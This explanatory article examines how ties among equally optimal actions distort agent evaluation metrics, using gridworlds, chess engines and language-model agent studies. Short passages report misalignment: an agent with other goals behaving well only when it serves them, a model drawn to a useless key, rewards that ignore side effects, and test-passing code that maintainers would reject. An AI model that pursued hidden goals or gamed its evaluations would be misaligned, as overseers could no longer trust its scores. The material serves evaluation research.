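# Measuring agent competence and alignment when many actions are equally correct

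## Equally good actions and the ways to score them

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a person or program that observes its situation and chooses what to do next. The usual way to judge an agent is to compare its choices with correct ones. This works well when each situation has one correct action, but many situations have several. Two routes across town may take the same time. A software agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools such as search engines and code editors, may need two facts and be free to look them up in either order. An examiner who accepts only one of the good actions will mark the other wrong. The agent's choice between them doesn't affect the result, but it may still carry information about the agent, perhaps a preference or only a shortcut in how it chooses.

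### An example with ten correct answers

An agent moves on a large open grid, one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Its goal is three squares to the right and two squares up. The agent loses one point per step, and the walk ends at the goal. The shortest walk has five steps, three right and two up. The agent can take these steps in any order, so there are 5!/(3!·2!) = 10 shortest paths.

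A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation. "Go right until the goal is straight above, then go up" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin to choose between right and up whenever both lead closer to the goal. The action value, written $Q^*(s,a)$, is the total reward expected from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. At the start, going right or up uses one step and leaves four, so each has an action value of −5. Going left or down uses one step and leaves six, so each has an action value of −7.

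The optimal set contains all the actions in a situation that share the highest action value, here right and up. Two or more actions with exactly the same value form a tie. The regret of an action is the value lost by taking it instead of an optimal one, $\max_b Q^*(s,b) - Q^*(s,a)$. It is zero for right and up, and two for left and down. Eleven squares other than the goal lie on shortest paths. On six of them, right and up tie for best. On the other five, the agent is level with the goal or directly below it, and only one action is optimal.

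If the square to the right of the start is muddy, and entering it subtracts an extra 0.01 from the reward, going right is worth −5.01 and going up is worth −5. Only going up is strictly optimal, but few people would call going right a mistake. A near-tie is a set of actions whose values differ by less than a stated tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, going right and going up are a near-tie.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the optimal policy on its grids as one that gives every tied action the same probability. An agent that follows such a policy on this grid, tossing a coin at each tie, takes the path up-up-right-right-right in a quarter of its walks, because it meets only two ties on the way, and right-right-right-up-up in an eighth, because it meets three. It takes the first path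 twice as often as the second even though it has no preference at any single square. A measure of an agent's tie-breaking pattern, meaning how often it picks each of several equally good actions, should therefore count single decisions rather than whole paths.

### Where ties come from

Some ties come from symmetry. If a pillar stands midway between the agent and a goal straight ahead, the detour on the left mirrors the detour on the right. *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026), a mathematical paper on simplified descriptions of decision problems, points out that no fixed rule for choosing from a tied set can pick the same action under every relabelling of the actions. If the two detours swap names, the tied set stays the same, but a rule that always picks the same name now picks the other detour. A program without randomness has to break ties in some consistent way, so a tie-breaking pattern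 alone is weak evidence of a preference.

The ten paths on the grid tie because the order of the steps does not matter. *Symmetry-Based Search Space Reduction For Grid Maps* (2011) calls two paths symmetric if they share a start and a goal and one can be turned into the other by reordering its moves. Designers of route-finding programs treat exploring several symmetric paths as wasted work. *Jump Point Search Pathfinding in 4-connected Grids* (Baum, 2025) keeps only the path that makes its horizontal moves first, which leaves one of the ten paths on an open grid. Some steps in software tasks can also be reordered. LangChain, which offers tools for testing agents, has an "unordered" mode for tasks in which the agent gathers information and the sequence is irrelevant. Its example for the strict mode is an agent that must look up a policy before it authorises something. Someone has to check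 whether the steps in a given task can be reordered.

Interchangeable tools, such as two commands that print the same file, also produce ties. If one command is slower and the objective counts time, the two are no longer tied.

Rounding can create a tie or destroy one. In a table that keeps one decimal place, the muddy square's effect disappears and both moves are worth −5.0. Two sums that should be equal may also differ in their last decimal places when a computer calculates them. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) therefore counts two losses as equal when they differ by no more than $10^{-12}$. The paper also reports that tolerances of zero and $10^{-8}$ give the same tied sets on its data. This is a good check to report because it shows that the choice of tolerance did not decide the result.

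Pass/fail rewards probably produce the most ties. Suppose the agent on the grid gets one point for eventually reaching the goal and loses none for taking steps. Going left is still worth one point because the agent can always come back, so all four directions tie. Actions also tie when they all fail. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) restarted agents from 12 failed software tasks and tried three ways of recovering: retrying, verifying the current result, or replacing the agent. If each way gets one attempt and all three fail, all three are "best" with a score of zero. With GPT-5.6 Luna, separate batches of attempts produced the same set of best actions in 85.4% of comparisons, and in all of those matches every attempt had failed. Actions picked this way then worked 1.4% of the time. The actions tied in the results of a few attempts, but their underlying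 chances of success may well have differed.

### A tie depends on the objective and the rules

The pass/fail grid has the same squares and moves as the grid with a step penalty, but the different reward changes which actions are optimal. Changing the rules can also do this. In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) built 60 small story worlds in which a language model may read some records and then travel back in time, usually to make a single change. In one story, a troupe can dance only if a golden dragon head was on its van and it goes to the right gate. A notice names the gate, and a photograph shows whether the head was left behind. The story is run under two rules, with prompts that differ in one paragraph. Under the first, reading only gives the agent information, so its chance of success is 100% whether it opens the photograph or the notice first. Under the second, whatever the agent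 has read stays true. Opening the photograph then cuts the chance to 30%, because seven times in ten it shows the head still on its stand, and the agent can no longer carry it to the van.

When an objective leaves out a harm, actions that cause it can tie with actions that don't. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase on the way. If a vase sits on the grid one square right and one square up from the start, six of the ten shortest paths run through it. While the reward counts only steps, those six tie with the other four, and an agent that tosses a fair coin at every tie breaks the vase half the time. With any penalty for breakage, however small, the first move is still a tie, but the only correct second move is to continue in the same direction.

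### Four families of score

Suppose the agent has finished its walk and someone wants to grade it.

The easiest method is to compare the walk with an answer key. The grader needs one recorded action per situation, the reference action, and computes single-reference accuracy, the share of decisions in which the agent took it. This gives no credit for any other good action. If a program wrote the key, the score also depends on how that program breaks ties. A key made with Baum's ordering would have the agent go right first, a convention meant to shrink a search. The same method works on whole sequences of tool calls. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents*, the manual of a commercial testing service, describes an exact match, which requires identical calls in identical order, and an any-order match, which requires only that all the reference calls appear. With moves in place of tool calls,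 any-order match accepts all ten shortest paths. Because it permits extra calls, it also accepts a seven-step walk that starts left and comes back.

Set accuracy is the share of decisions in which the agent took any action in the optimal set. Arghal and colleagues score moves this way, and so does *Choosing What to Observe* (2026), an audit of agents that decide which part of an image to uncover. The audit's replay program breaks ties by menu order, but an agent gets credit for any action in the full set. The grader therefore has to know the full set, not just one optimal action. *Less Is Harder Than More* proves that a description of the situations can be detailed enough to pick an optimal action in every situation but not to identify all the optimal actions. Graders may also disagree about the set. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* compares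 an automatic grader with human ones by whether their first-listed best actions match, whether their best sets overlap and whether the sets are equal. If one grader lists {right, up} and another lists {up}, the sets overlap, but the first-listed actions differ and the sets are not equal. Set accuracy doesn't measure which optimal action the agent took or how bad a suboptimal action was.

Regret measures how bad a miss was, so the grader needs a value for every action. Zhang uses a solver to compute the exact chance of success after every possible read, and sums the regret over all the steps of an episode. On the grid, that sum is the number of wasted steps. Near-ties cause little trouble, since stepping in the mud adds only 0.01 to the regret, but a grader who wants to count errors must still choose a threshold. Zhang counts a read of a side record as harmful only if it lowers the chance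 of success by more than half a percentage point. Like set accuracy, regret ignores which of the tied actions the agent chose, and it can be no better than the reward used to compute it.

A grader can also check only the final outcome, which requires a test of the end state but no knowledge of the steps. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software, uses this method. According to the research group Epoch AI, its grader applies the agent's code change and runs two sets of tests. The score doesn't reflect whether the agent wasted steps or got lucky. In principle any working solution passes, but OpenAI warns that such tests can be overly strict because programmers wrote them to validate one specific change. An overly strict test in effect requires the agent's solution to match a reference.

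Three walks show how the scores come apart when the answer key prefers horizontal moves:

| Walk | Single-reference accuracy | Set accuracy | Regret | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, right, up, up | 100% | 100% | 0 | yes |
| up, up, right, right, right | 60% | 100% | 0 | yes |
| left, right, right, right, right, up, up | 86% | 86% | 2 | yes |

By the answer key, the walk with a detour beats a perfect one.

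### Competence and alignment

Competence concerns whether an agent picks from the optimal set. On the grid, an agent that goes either right or up at every tie is acting competently. Alignment is the fit between what an agent pursues and what people want from it. It depends on what determines the agent's choice within the set and on whether the set itself reflects what people want.

The objective scores every action in the set equally, so any other influence can affect the choice without lowering the score. Arghal and colleagues tested for such an influence by giving a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, a grid with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them. The model collected the key in 67% of its walks. They also ran the same grid without the key, which was necessary because a model may favour one path for reasons unrelated to the key. They guess that the model learned in training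 to associate keys with progress in games.

The same researchers warn that an agent may fail at a task because it lacks the skill, not because it lacks the goal, and that an agent with other goals may behave well when doing so serves them. Ties partly solve this problem, since both paths are correct and skill gives no reason to prefer either. But the agent may still wrongly believe that one path is shorter, or may favour whichever option comes first in a list (position bias). Even an even split does not show whether the agent considers the options equally good or cannot rank them.

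The set of actions counted as correct can also be wrong. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) gave each environment a reward that the agent sees and a hidden performance function that captures what the designers want. In one environment, a box blocks the agent's way. The designers prefer a longer route that pushes the box to the right, where the agent could still move it back. The visible reward favours a shorter route that pushes the box down irreversibly, so an agent with perfect set accuracy under that reward takes the shorter route. Only the hidden function penalises this, deducting 5 points if the box ends against a wall and 10 if it ends in a corner. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) includes a more extreme case, in which a robot ought to harvest apples but its stated reward is zero everywhere. Every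 policy is therefore optimal, and a robot that does nothing has zero regret. Shah and colleagues infer the missing preferences from the state in which the robot finds the world. Two apples already in a basket suggest that someone wants apples picked, and an unbroken vase in a busy room suggests that someone has been walking around it.

Code changes that pass the same tests are tied in this sense too. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes written by AI models of 2024 and 2025, nearly all of which had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing changes. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted. The models could not revise their work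 after feedback, as a human contributor would, so the result is not an upper limit on what they can do. Some rejections were about style and local conventions, and others were about bugs that the tests had missed, so a tie under those tests could hide a difference in competence as well as taste.

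## How ties distort accuracy: the arithmetic

### What a perfect agent scores

Take an agent that always picks from the optimal set, gives every tied action the same probability and has never seen the answer key. In a situation $s$ with $k(s)$ optimal actions, it takes the reference action with probability $1/k(s)$. It makes no difference how the makers of the key chose that action. If they listed action $a$ with probability $p_a$, the chance of a match is $\sum_a p_a \cdot 1/k(s)$, and the $p_a$ add up to one. Over a test with $N$ situations, the agent's expected single-reference accuracy is therefore

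$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} \frac{1}{k(s)}.$$

The expected score is an average of reciprocals, which differs from the reciprocal of the average. If half the situations have one optimal action and half have three, the average is two, whose reciprocal is 50%, but the expected score is 67%.

The score also depends on which situations the test includes. On the grid with ten shortest paths, right and up tie on six of the eleven squares. If the test includes each square once, the coin-tossing agent scores 8/11, or 73%, on average. If the test instead uses the squares the agent visits on its own walks, the average is 69%, because the agent meets an average of 3.125 ties in its five steps and disagrees with the answer key on half of them.

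When an agent always acts optimally and breaks ties by a fixed rule, its accuracy depends heavily on whether that rule matches the answer key's. If the rules agree, it scores 100%. If it always takes a different tied action from the one in the key, it matches the key only where there is a single optimal action, so it scores 45% on the eleven squares.

Grading whole paths makes the penalty much larger. An agent that chooses uniformly among the ten shortest paths matches the answer key 10% of the time. An agent that tosses a coin at each tie takes some paths more often than others, so its score depends on which path is in the key. It scores 12.5% if that path makes all its right moves first and 25% if it makes all its up moves first.

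One real example is ChessBench, a dataset of positions from 10 million human chess games, introduced in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). The chess engine Stockfish 16 estimated a win percentage for every legal move, and the researchers treated the move with the highest percentage as the correct answer, choosing arbitrarily when several tied. They also set every forced checkmate to 100%, regardless of length, so all moves that force mate are tied. One small network, trained to predict the win percentages, chose the correct answer in 63.0% of test positions. The same network solved 83.3% of a set of chess puzzles, even though a puzzle counts as solved only if the whole sequence of moves matches. Ties and near-ties may explain part of this gap, since a network trained only on win percentages can't learn which of several equal moves was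 arbitrarily chosen. But puzzles also differ from ordinary positions in other ways, so we can't tell from these two figures how much of the gap is due to ties.

### A worse agent that outranks a perfect one

Agents lose different shares of their points to ties, so ties can change their ranking. Suppose a test has 100 situations, 50 with one optimal action and 50 with two. Agent A always picks an optimal action and chooses at random when two are tied, so its expected score is 50 matches with the answer key in the first group and 25 in the second. Agent B picks a bad action in 10 situations of each group, but otherwise picks an optimal action and breaks ties by the same rule as the answer key.

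| Agent | Errors | Single-reference accuracy | Set accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: perfect, tosses a coin | 0 | 75% | 100% |
| B: shares the key's tie rule | 20 | 80% | 80% |
| B with the opposite tie rule | 20 | 40% | 80% |

B scores higher than A against the key. Any agent that shares the key's tie rule and errs in fewer than 25 situations will outscore A on average. Changing only B's tie rule moves its score by 40 points.

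A larger test makes the wrong ranking more likely. With 100 situations, A's score varies by about 3.5 points from test to test, so A beats B by luck about 6% of the time. With 10,000 situations in the same proportions, the variation shrinks to about a third of a point but the gap stays at five points, so the wrong ranking is nearly certain. A grader can't fix A's score by treating 75% as the maximum and dividing by it, because B would then score 107%.

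An agent could easily learn a key's tie rule by training on labels from the program that made the key. Ruoss and colleagues trained one network to copy Stockfish's chosen moves, which would have helped it match the key at ties if Stockfish's arbitrary choices followed a pattern. This network matched the key 56.7% of the time, less often than the value-trained network, but it also had far fewer training examples, so the comparison can't rule out such an advantage.

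Running the agent several times does not remove the problem either. In *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025) studied language models that change their answers when the options of a multiple-choice question are reordered. They point out that an average score of 0.5 can come from a model that is reliably right on half the questions or from one that has an even chance on every question. Their remedy, "worst accuracy", gives credit for a question only if the model is right under every ordering tested. This makes sense for their questions, which each have one correct answer. But when several actions are equally correct and the key lists only one, a similar rule would penalize harmless variation even more than ordinary accuracy does. If two actions tie, an agent that picks between them at random matches the key in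 all of three runs only 12.5% of the time.

The same distortion can waste effort during an evaluation. In *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing*, Stephenson, Newcombe and colleagues (2026) wanted to find the best program for each of many games using a limited number of trial runs. The usual error measure assumes each game has one best program, but in some games several programs always win, so they changed the measure to accept any program with the highest expected reward. They also argue that an older method for allocating the runs does badly on their problem because it uses many of them trying to separate equally good programs. They mainly report regret, which isn't affected by the choice between such programs.

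### Set accuracy makes guessing easier

Set accuracy ranks A above B again, but it also raises the score of an agent that chooses at random. If a situation has $n$ legal actions and $k$ of them are optimal, a random choice is right with probability $k/n$. The chance baseline for a test is the average of $k/n$ over its situations. For the eleven grid squares, each with four moves, the baseline is 39%, compared with 25% under single-reference accuracy.

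A standard correction rescales the score so that guessing gets 0 and perfect play gets 1:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}.$$

Correcting for chance turns a set accuracy of 80% into 0.55/0.75 = 0.73 when chance is 25%, and into 0.05/0.25 = 0.20 when chance is 75%. One way to read the 0.20 is that the agent knows a right action in a fifth of the situations and guesses in the rest. The correction does not fix a bad answer key. If every situation in the example above has four legal actions, A's corrected single-reference score is 0.67 and B's is 0.73, so B still scores higher.

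Situations in which every action is optimal need particular care, because an agent can't choose wrongly in them and so can score well even after it has failed. Suppose an agent earns a point only for reaching its goal, but on the first of ten steps it falls into a pit it can't get out of. Every action in the pit is worth zero, so all of them are optimal, and the agent finishes with a set accuracy of 90%. If the grader drops the situations without a wrong answer, only the first step counts, and the agent scores zero out of one.

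The correction above drops them automatically, provided the grader applies it to the whole test at once. Let $x_s$ be 1 if the agent's action in situation $s$ was optimal and 0 otherwise, and let $c_s = k(s)/n(s)$. The corrected score is then

$$\frac{\sum_s (x_s - c_s)}{\sum_s (1 - c_s)}.$$

Where every action is optimal, $x_s$ and $c_s$ are both 1, so the situation adds zero to both the numerator and the denominator. The formula also gives less weight to other easy situations. With four actions available, a situation with three optimal actions counts a third as much as a situation with one. A grader who instead corrects each situation separately and then averages gets zero divided by zero in the all-optimal cases and must drop them by hand. Those cases are still worth keeping in a separate file because they show an agent's tie-breaking pattern most clearly.

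Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, had to make these choices for millions of chess moves. They used positions with at most six pieces, for which a complete table gives the result under perfect play, and called a move a blunder if it made that result worse. They excluded positions where no move could be a blunder, including all lost ones. For each remaining position they computed the "blunder potential", the share of legal moves that are blunders, which is one minus the chance baseline. Blunder potential mattered more than skill. Among online players rated from 1200 to 1800, a wide range in chess, the weakest blundered less often than the strongest if their positions had a blunder potential 0.2 lower. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often at a potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did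 at 0.3. If agents face different positions, an uncorrected comparison could easily reflect how hard the positions were instead of how skilled the agents are.

Anderson and colleagues' data also give a reason to doubt the standard correction, which treats every error as an unlucky guess. They fitted a different model, in which a player is $c$ times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. With blunder potential $\beta$, the blunder rate is then $\beta/(c-(c-1)\beta)$. The best fit was about $c = 15$ for the online players and 100 for the tournament professionals. At a blunder potential of 0.25, a player with $c = 15$ errs 2.2% of the time, for a corrected score of 0.91. At 0.75, the same player errs 16.7% of the time and the corrected score falls to 0.78, although the player's skill, as the model defines it, hasn't changed. For this player, the correction removes little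 of the advantage of an easy test, since it narrows the gap between the two scores only from 14.5 to 13.5 percentage points. It is safer to compare agents on the same situations and to publish the chance baseline next to the raw score.

### Penalising a harmless habit

Some evaluations compare the probabilities of an agent's actions with those of an optimal policy, instead of grading one choice at a time. The result then depends on which optimal policy the evaluator picks, usually the one that gives tied actions equal probability.

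A common measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities $P$ and $Q$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each of them with their midpoint $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{M(a)} + \tfrac12\sum_a Q(a)\log_2\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}.$$

An action with zero probability under $P$ or $Q$ adds nothing to that distribution's sum. The divergence is 0 bits when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and 1 bit when they have no action in common.

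Suppose right and up tie, and the agent always goes right. Then $P = (1, 0)$, $Q = (½, ½)$ and $M = (¾, ¼)$. The first sum is $\log_2(4/3) = 0.415$ and the second is $½\log_2(2/3) + ½\log_2 2 = 0.208$. Their average is the divergence, 0.311 bits, even though the agent's regret is zero. With a three-way tie, an agent that always picks the same one of the tied actions has a divergence of 0.459 bits.

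An agent that picks among all four directions at random goes the wrong way half the time and loses one point per decision on average. Its probabilities are ¼ each, the reference policy's are ½, ½, 0 and 0, and the divergence is again 0.311 bits. By this measure, a flawless agent that always picks the same correct direction is no better than one that moves at random. An agent that goes the wrong way a fifth of the time but splits its other moves evenly has a lower divergence than both, at 0.108 bits.

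Small samples cause another problem. If the evaluator estimates the agent's probabilities from its recorded moves and the agent visited a square only once, the estimate is (1, 0) or (0, 1). This is true even for an agent that tosses a fair coin, so that agent also gets 0.311 bits. Arghal and colleagues average such a divergence over all the squares an agent visited, but they also report set accuracy, which has neither problem.

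Merging the tied actions into one category before computing the divergence fixes this problem. The agent that always goes right then scores zero, and the random agent still scores 0.311. The unmerged divergence is still useful for describing how an agent breaks ties, but it does not measure competence.

### Winning moves that never win

Set accuracy has so far needed only adjustments, but it fails outright in one kind of task, where an agent can choose an optimal action every time and still achieve nothing.

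In the earlier pass/fail grid, all four directions tie because the agent gets one point for arriving and loses nothing for its steps. An agent that keeps stepping left and right has a set accuracy of 100% and never arrives. This happens because the definition of action value assumes that the agent acts optimally *afterwards*. Each step counts as correct because the agent could still walk to the goal later, even though it never does.

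A short sum shows where the point goes. Write $V^*(s)$ for the highest action value in situation $s$. By definition, $V^*(s)$ is the value of the action taken plus its regret, and the value of the action taken is the immediate reward plus the expected $V^*$ of the next situation. Adding this up over $n$ steps gives

$$V^*(s_0) = \mathbb{E}[\text{reward so far}] + \mathbb{E}[\text{regret so far}] + \mathbb{E}[V^*(s_n)].$$

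For the agent that shuttles left and right, the reward and regret stay at zero, and the last term stays at one forever. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) studies how to reach a target without first entering a forbidden region, such as how to land an aircraft without a collision. It calls a policy "thrifty" if its actions never lose value, and "equalizing" if the value left in unfinished attempts shrinks to zero. An optimal policy has to be both, but set accuracy and regret only check whether it is thrifty.

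In many tasks, an agent that never gives value away is guaranteed to get the full value. This is true of Connect Four, where every move fills a space, so the game has to end. Discounting gives the same guarantee by making later rewards worth less, which forces the leftover term towards zero. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) states that a policy for a discounted problem is optimal exactly when it picks a highest-valued action in every situation. The guarantee can fail when an agent can keep returning to the same situations with no penalty for delay.

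In chess, if only a win, a draw or a loss counts, every move that keeps a forced win has the same value. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) had the language model Claude Sonnet 5 write every weight of a chess-playing network directly, without training it. The network played king and queen against a lone king, an ending that takes at most ten moves to win. The stronger side can throw away the win only by losing the queen or by stalemate, a draw in which the opponent isn't in check but has no legal move. The network avoided both whenever possible in all 144,508 positions, so every move it chose was correct by the win-draw-loss standard. It also gave checkmate in all 2,448 positions where it could do so in one move. Yet it won only 9.13% of 3,000 games against an opponent that always chose the most awkward reply.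 The rest reached the move limit, which was three times the length of the longest necessary win.

Chess does have rules against endless play, such as a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A grader who includes the move count in the situation will eventually record an error, when a wasted move leaves too few moves to win before the draw. But every move after that leads to the same draw and so counts as correct. With one error in a game of about fifty moves, the agent's set accuracy would still be about 98%.

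Trained programs can also switch between winning plans without finishing the game. The networks of Ruoss and colleagues sort win percentages into 128 equal bins, so several moves in a very strong position can share the top bin. In one game against a human, a network could have forced mate in three moves but chose a mate in five. This would have been harmless if it had kept to the longer plan, but it had no memory of its earlier moves and could switch plans. Such an agent sometimes misses a nearly certain win, and it might draw or even lose, because small chances of a mistake add up as the game goes on. To address this, the researchers had the program play Stockfish's top move whenever the five best moves all had predicted win chances above 99% and Stockfish agreed. They suggest that the weakness may be one reason why their largest network was rated 2895 against humans but only 2299 against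 other programs, since humans tend to resign lost positions and programs play on.

AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, has no incentive to win quickly. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) describes its play in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Near the end of one game, every available move had an estimated value above 0.99, and AlphaZero sometimes put off the win. It couldn't do so forever, because a Hex board fills up. In a chess game printed in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), the program passed over a tempting check for a slower route and still delivered checkmate. A slow move by itself is therefore weak evidence of incompetence, and the agent has to be judged by the share of games it goes on to win.

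### Counting steps and measuring progress

The simplest fix is to subtract one point for each step. Every detour on the grid then adds to the regret, and an agent that never reaches the goal loses points without limit. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) shows that this works only if some policy is certain to reach the goal. On a climb of Mount Everest, every plan carries some risk of death. If the penalty for failure is infinite, every plan has an infinite expected penalty, so all the plans tie again.

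A finite penalty for failure breaks that tie, but it can also make a faster, riskier plan score higher than a safer one. Suppose reaching the goal earns one point, the safe route takes nine steps, and a shortcut takes five but fails at the end one time in twenty. The safe route scores higher only if the penalty per step is less than 0.0125 points. Where nothing should outweigh success, Kolobov and colleagues propose maximising the chance of reaching the goal first, and using step penalties only to choose among the plans that achieve that maximum. In chess, this means preserving the win first, then winning in as few moves as possible. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the chess program Leela Chess Zero has a similar but looser option, a small term in its search that favours shorter wins, based on a prediction of how long the game will last.

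Accepting near-ties in grading can hide a very small cost. With a discount of 1% per step instead of a step cost, the point at the goal is worth 0.951 after five steps and 0.932 after seven. A grader who accepts near-ties within 0.05 will accept the step to the left, and the next one, because any single step loses less than 0.02. More generally, small losses that add up over many steps are a problem for estimated values.

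A progress measure takes the other approach and leaves the reward alone. It gives each situation a whole number, such as the number of moves still needed to win against the best defence, and the test is whether the agent's action lowers that number. *Symbolic Planning and Control Using Game Theory and Grammatical Inference* (2012) observes that a strategy that only keeps a player inside the winning region makes a win possible but doesn't guarantee one. *Games on Graphs* (2024) proves that progress is enough in games with a target to reach. The number can't fall below zero, so if it falls on every turn, the player must reach the target.

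When the number is the exact distance to the goal, this test is the same as set accuracy with a step cost. One move can shorten the distance by at most one, so any move that shortens it is also a fastest one. Garrido Merchán reports that in the queen ending, the network's move brought mate closer in 39.06% of positions. The network's score had been perfect when moves were scored only by win, draw or loss, and the lower score is far more consistent with its failure to finish.

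This standard may be too strict for some purposes, since it counts a sure win in five moves as wrong whenever there is one in three. Setting a deadline is less strict. *A Novel Approach to Solving Goal-Achieving Problems for Board Games* (2021) describes a program for a small version of Go that learned its chances of winning within $d$ moves, for every $d$ from 1 to 30. The same idea works for grading. On the grid, an agent with nine steps to reach a goal five steps away can make two moves in the wrong direction and still arrive in time. Until it has made them, all four directions are equally correct. After that, only moves towards the goal are correct, so the agent that shuttles left and right makes its first recorded error on its third step to the left.

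## Tests in environments with known answers: grids, planning problems and games

In grids, formal planning problems and small games, a program given all the rules can compute the exact value of each action. A grader can therefore accept every optimal action instead of relying on an answer key. The scores still need careful interpretation, because some situations have more ties than others and in some games the choice between equal actions decides who wins.

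### Open floors and mazes

Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B a complete text map of a grid and asked it for one move at a time. They told it to take the fewest possible steps, so a detour counted as an error. The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares wide and had one of six wall densities, from an open floor to a maze without loops. They drew ten random grids for each combination of size and density, and the model made ten walks on each grid. A walk ended when the model reached the goal or had taken 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest path.

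The model's set accuracy was 100% on open floors, between 84.4% and 94.5% at the four middle densities, and 66.6% in mazes. Accuracy also fell with grid size, from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest.

Part of the drop in accuracy as wall density rises could come from guessing. On an open floor, two of the four moves are usually equally correct, so a random move is right up to half the time. A maze without loops has only one route, so a random move is right a quarter of the time.

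Suppose an agent knows a right move in a fixed share of situations and guesses in the rest. To score 66.6% in mazes, it must know a right move 55.5% of the time. On an open floor it would then score at most 77.7%, so ties would explain about 11 points of the 33-point fall. Even that is probably an overestimate, because it assumes that the agent sometimes walks into walls when it guesses. If it avoids walls, it usually has two directions to choose from in a maze corridor, and its guesses are right about half the time there too. Most of the fall must have another cause, such as longer and more winding routes.

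The maze score may also overstate the agent's competence. An agent that moves back and forth between two neighbouring squares makes every second move correctly, so it scores 50% without ever reaching the goal. In a walk that reaches the goal within the step limit, at least two thirds of the moves must be correct, because the walk needs at least as many correct moves as the shortest path has steps. The maze average is just below that minimum, so some walks must have failed.

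Arghal and colleagues also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected any of their measures, and they conclude that the model responds to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. This is good evidence about competence but little evidence about how the model breaks ties, because an agent that moved right at every tie would score 100% on both a grid and its mirror image.

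Chance also affects the results of their study of the model's internal activity. They trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from that activity, then worked out the best moves on the reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But the share was 88.4% on nearly open grids and 37.4% in mazes. When a reconstructed map has few walls, several moves are more often equally good, so a wrong move is more likely to match one of them by chance.

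### A useless key on one of two paths

In the test with two equally short paths, the model picked up the useless key in 67.3% of its walks. It reached the goal in 71.4% of them, compared with 75.5% on the same grid without the key.

Arghal and colleagues do not report how often the model took the same path when the key was absent, so the 67.3% has no baseline. Their results table lists key pickup in that condition as not applicable. The key added about 17 points if the model took that path in half of the control walks, but it had almost no effect if the model took it in two thirds of them, perhaps because it tends to go up before it goes right.

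They do report how much the walks with and without the key overlapped. The overlap, which is the number of squares two walks share divided by the number that either visited, averaged 65.6%. They read this as a substantial change in behaviour caused by the key. However, walks can differ without any key. If the model takes one path 67.3% of the time whether or not the key is there, two independent walks take different paths 44% of the time. The average overlap would then be 65.6% if walks on different paths shared about a fifth of their squares. If the model instead splits evenly between the paths in the control, they would need to share about a third. Both are plausible, so the overlap doesn't show whether the key changed the model's behaviour.

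The difference in success rates is also weak evidence. The plan was for 100 pairs of walks, but the three percentages are consistent with 98 or 49 pairs, not 100. With 98 pairs, a gap of 4.1 percentage points is four walks, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Two companion grids give some independent support for an attraction to keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of walks, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. The 75% figure needs a baseline too, because on open ground about half of all moves bring the agent closer to any given object. A cleaner version of the two-path test would put the key on each path in turn and compare how often the model takes each one.

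### Ties that depend on what the agent knows

When an agent is unsure of its situation, several actions may be equally good given what it believes but not in its actual situation. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, using GPT-OSS-20B on a nine-by-nine grid with a key and a door. They used probes to estimate what the model believed about its position, inferred from its moves how much it valued each situation, and computed regret from these inferred values.

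To allow for uncertainty, they averaged the regret over all the situations the model thought it might be in, and split the average into two parts. The first, the belief-action gap, is the value lost by not taking the best move given the belief. The second is the value of knowing the true situation. Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be on the left or the right of the goal. Going right is worth 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and going left is the reverse. Both moves have an expected value of 0.5, so the belief-action gap is zero for either move, and the value of knowing the true situation is 0.5. Only one of the moves is correct on the real grid, and set accuracy would count the other as an error.

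The model reasoned in words before each move. In situations that the probes had not seen in training, this reasoning cut the belief-action gap from 0.316 to 0.199 but raised the cost of uncertainty from 0.384 to 0.472. By this measure, the model acted more consistently with its beliefs, but those beliefs were less certain. The total fell only slightly, from 0.700 to 0.670.

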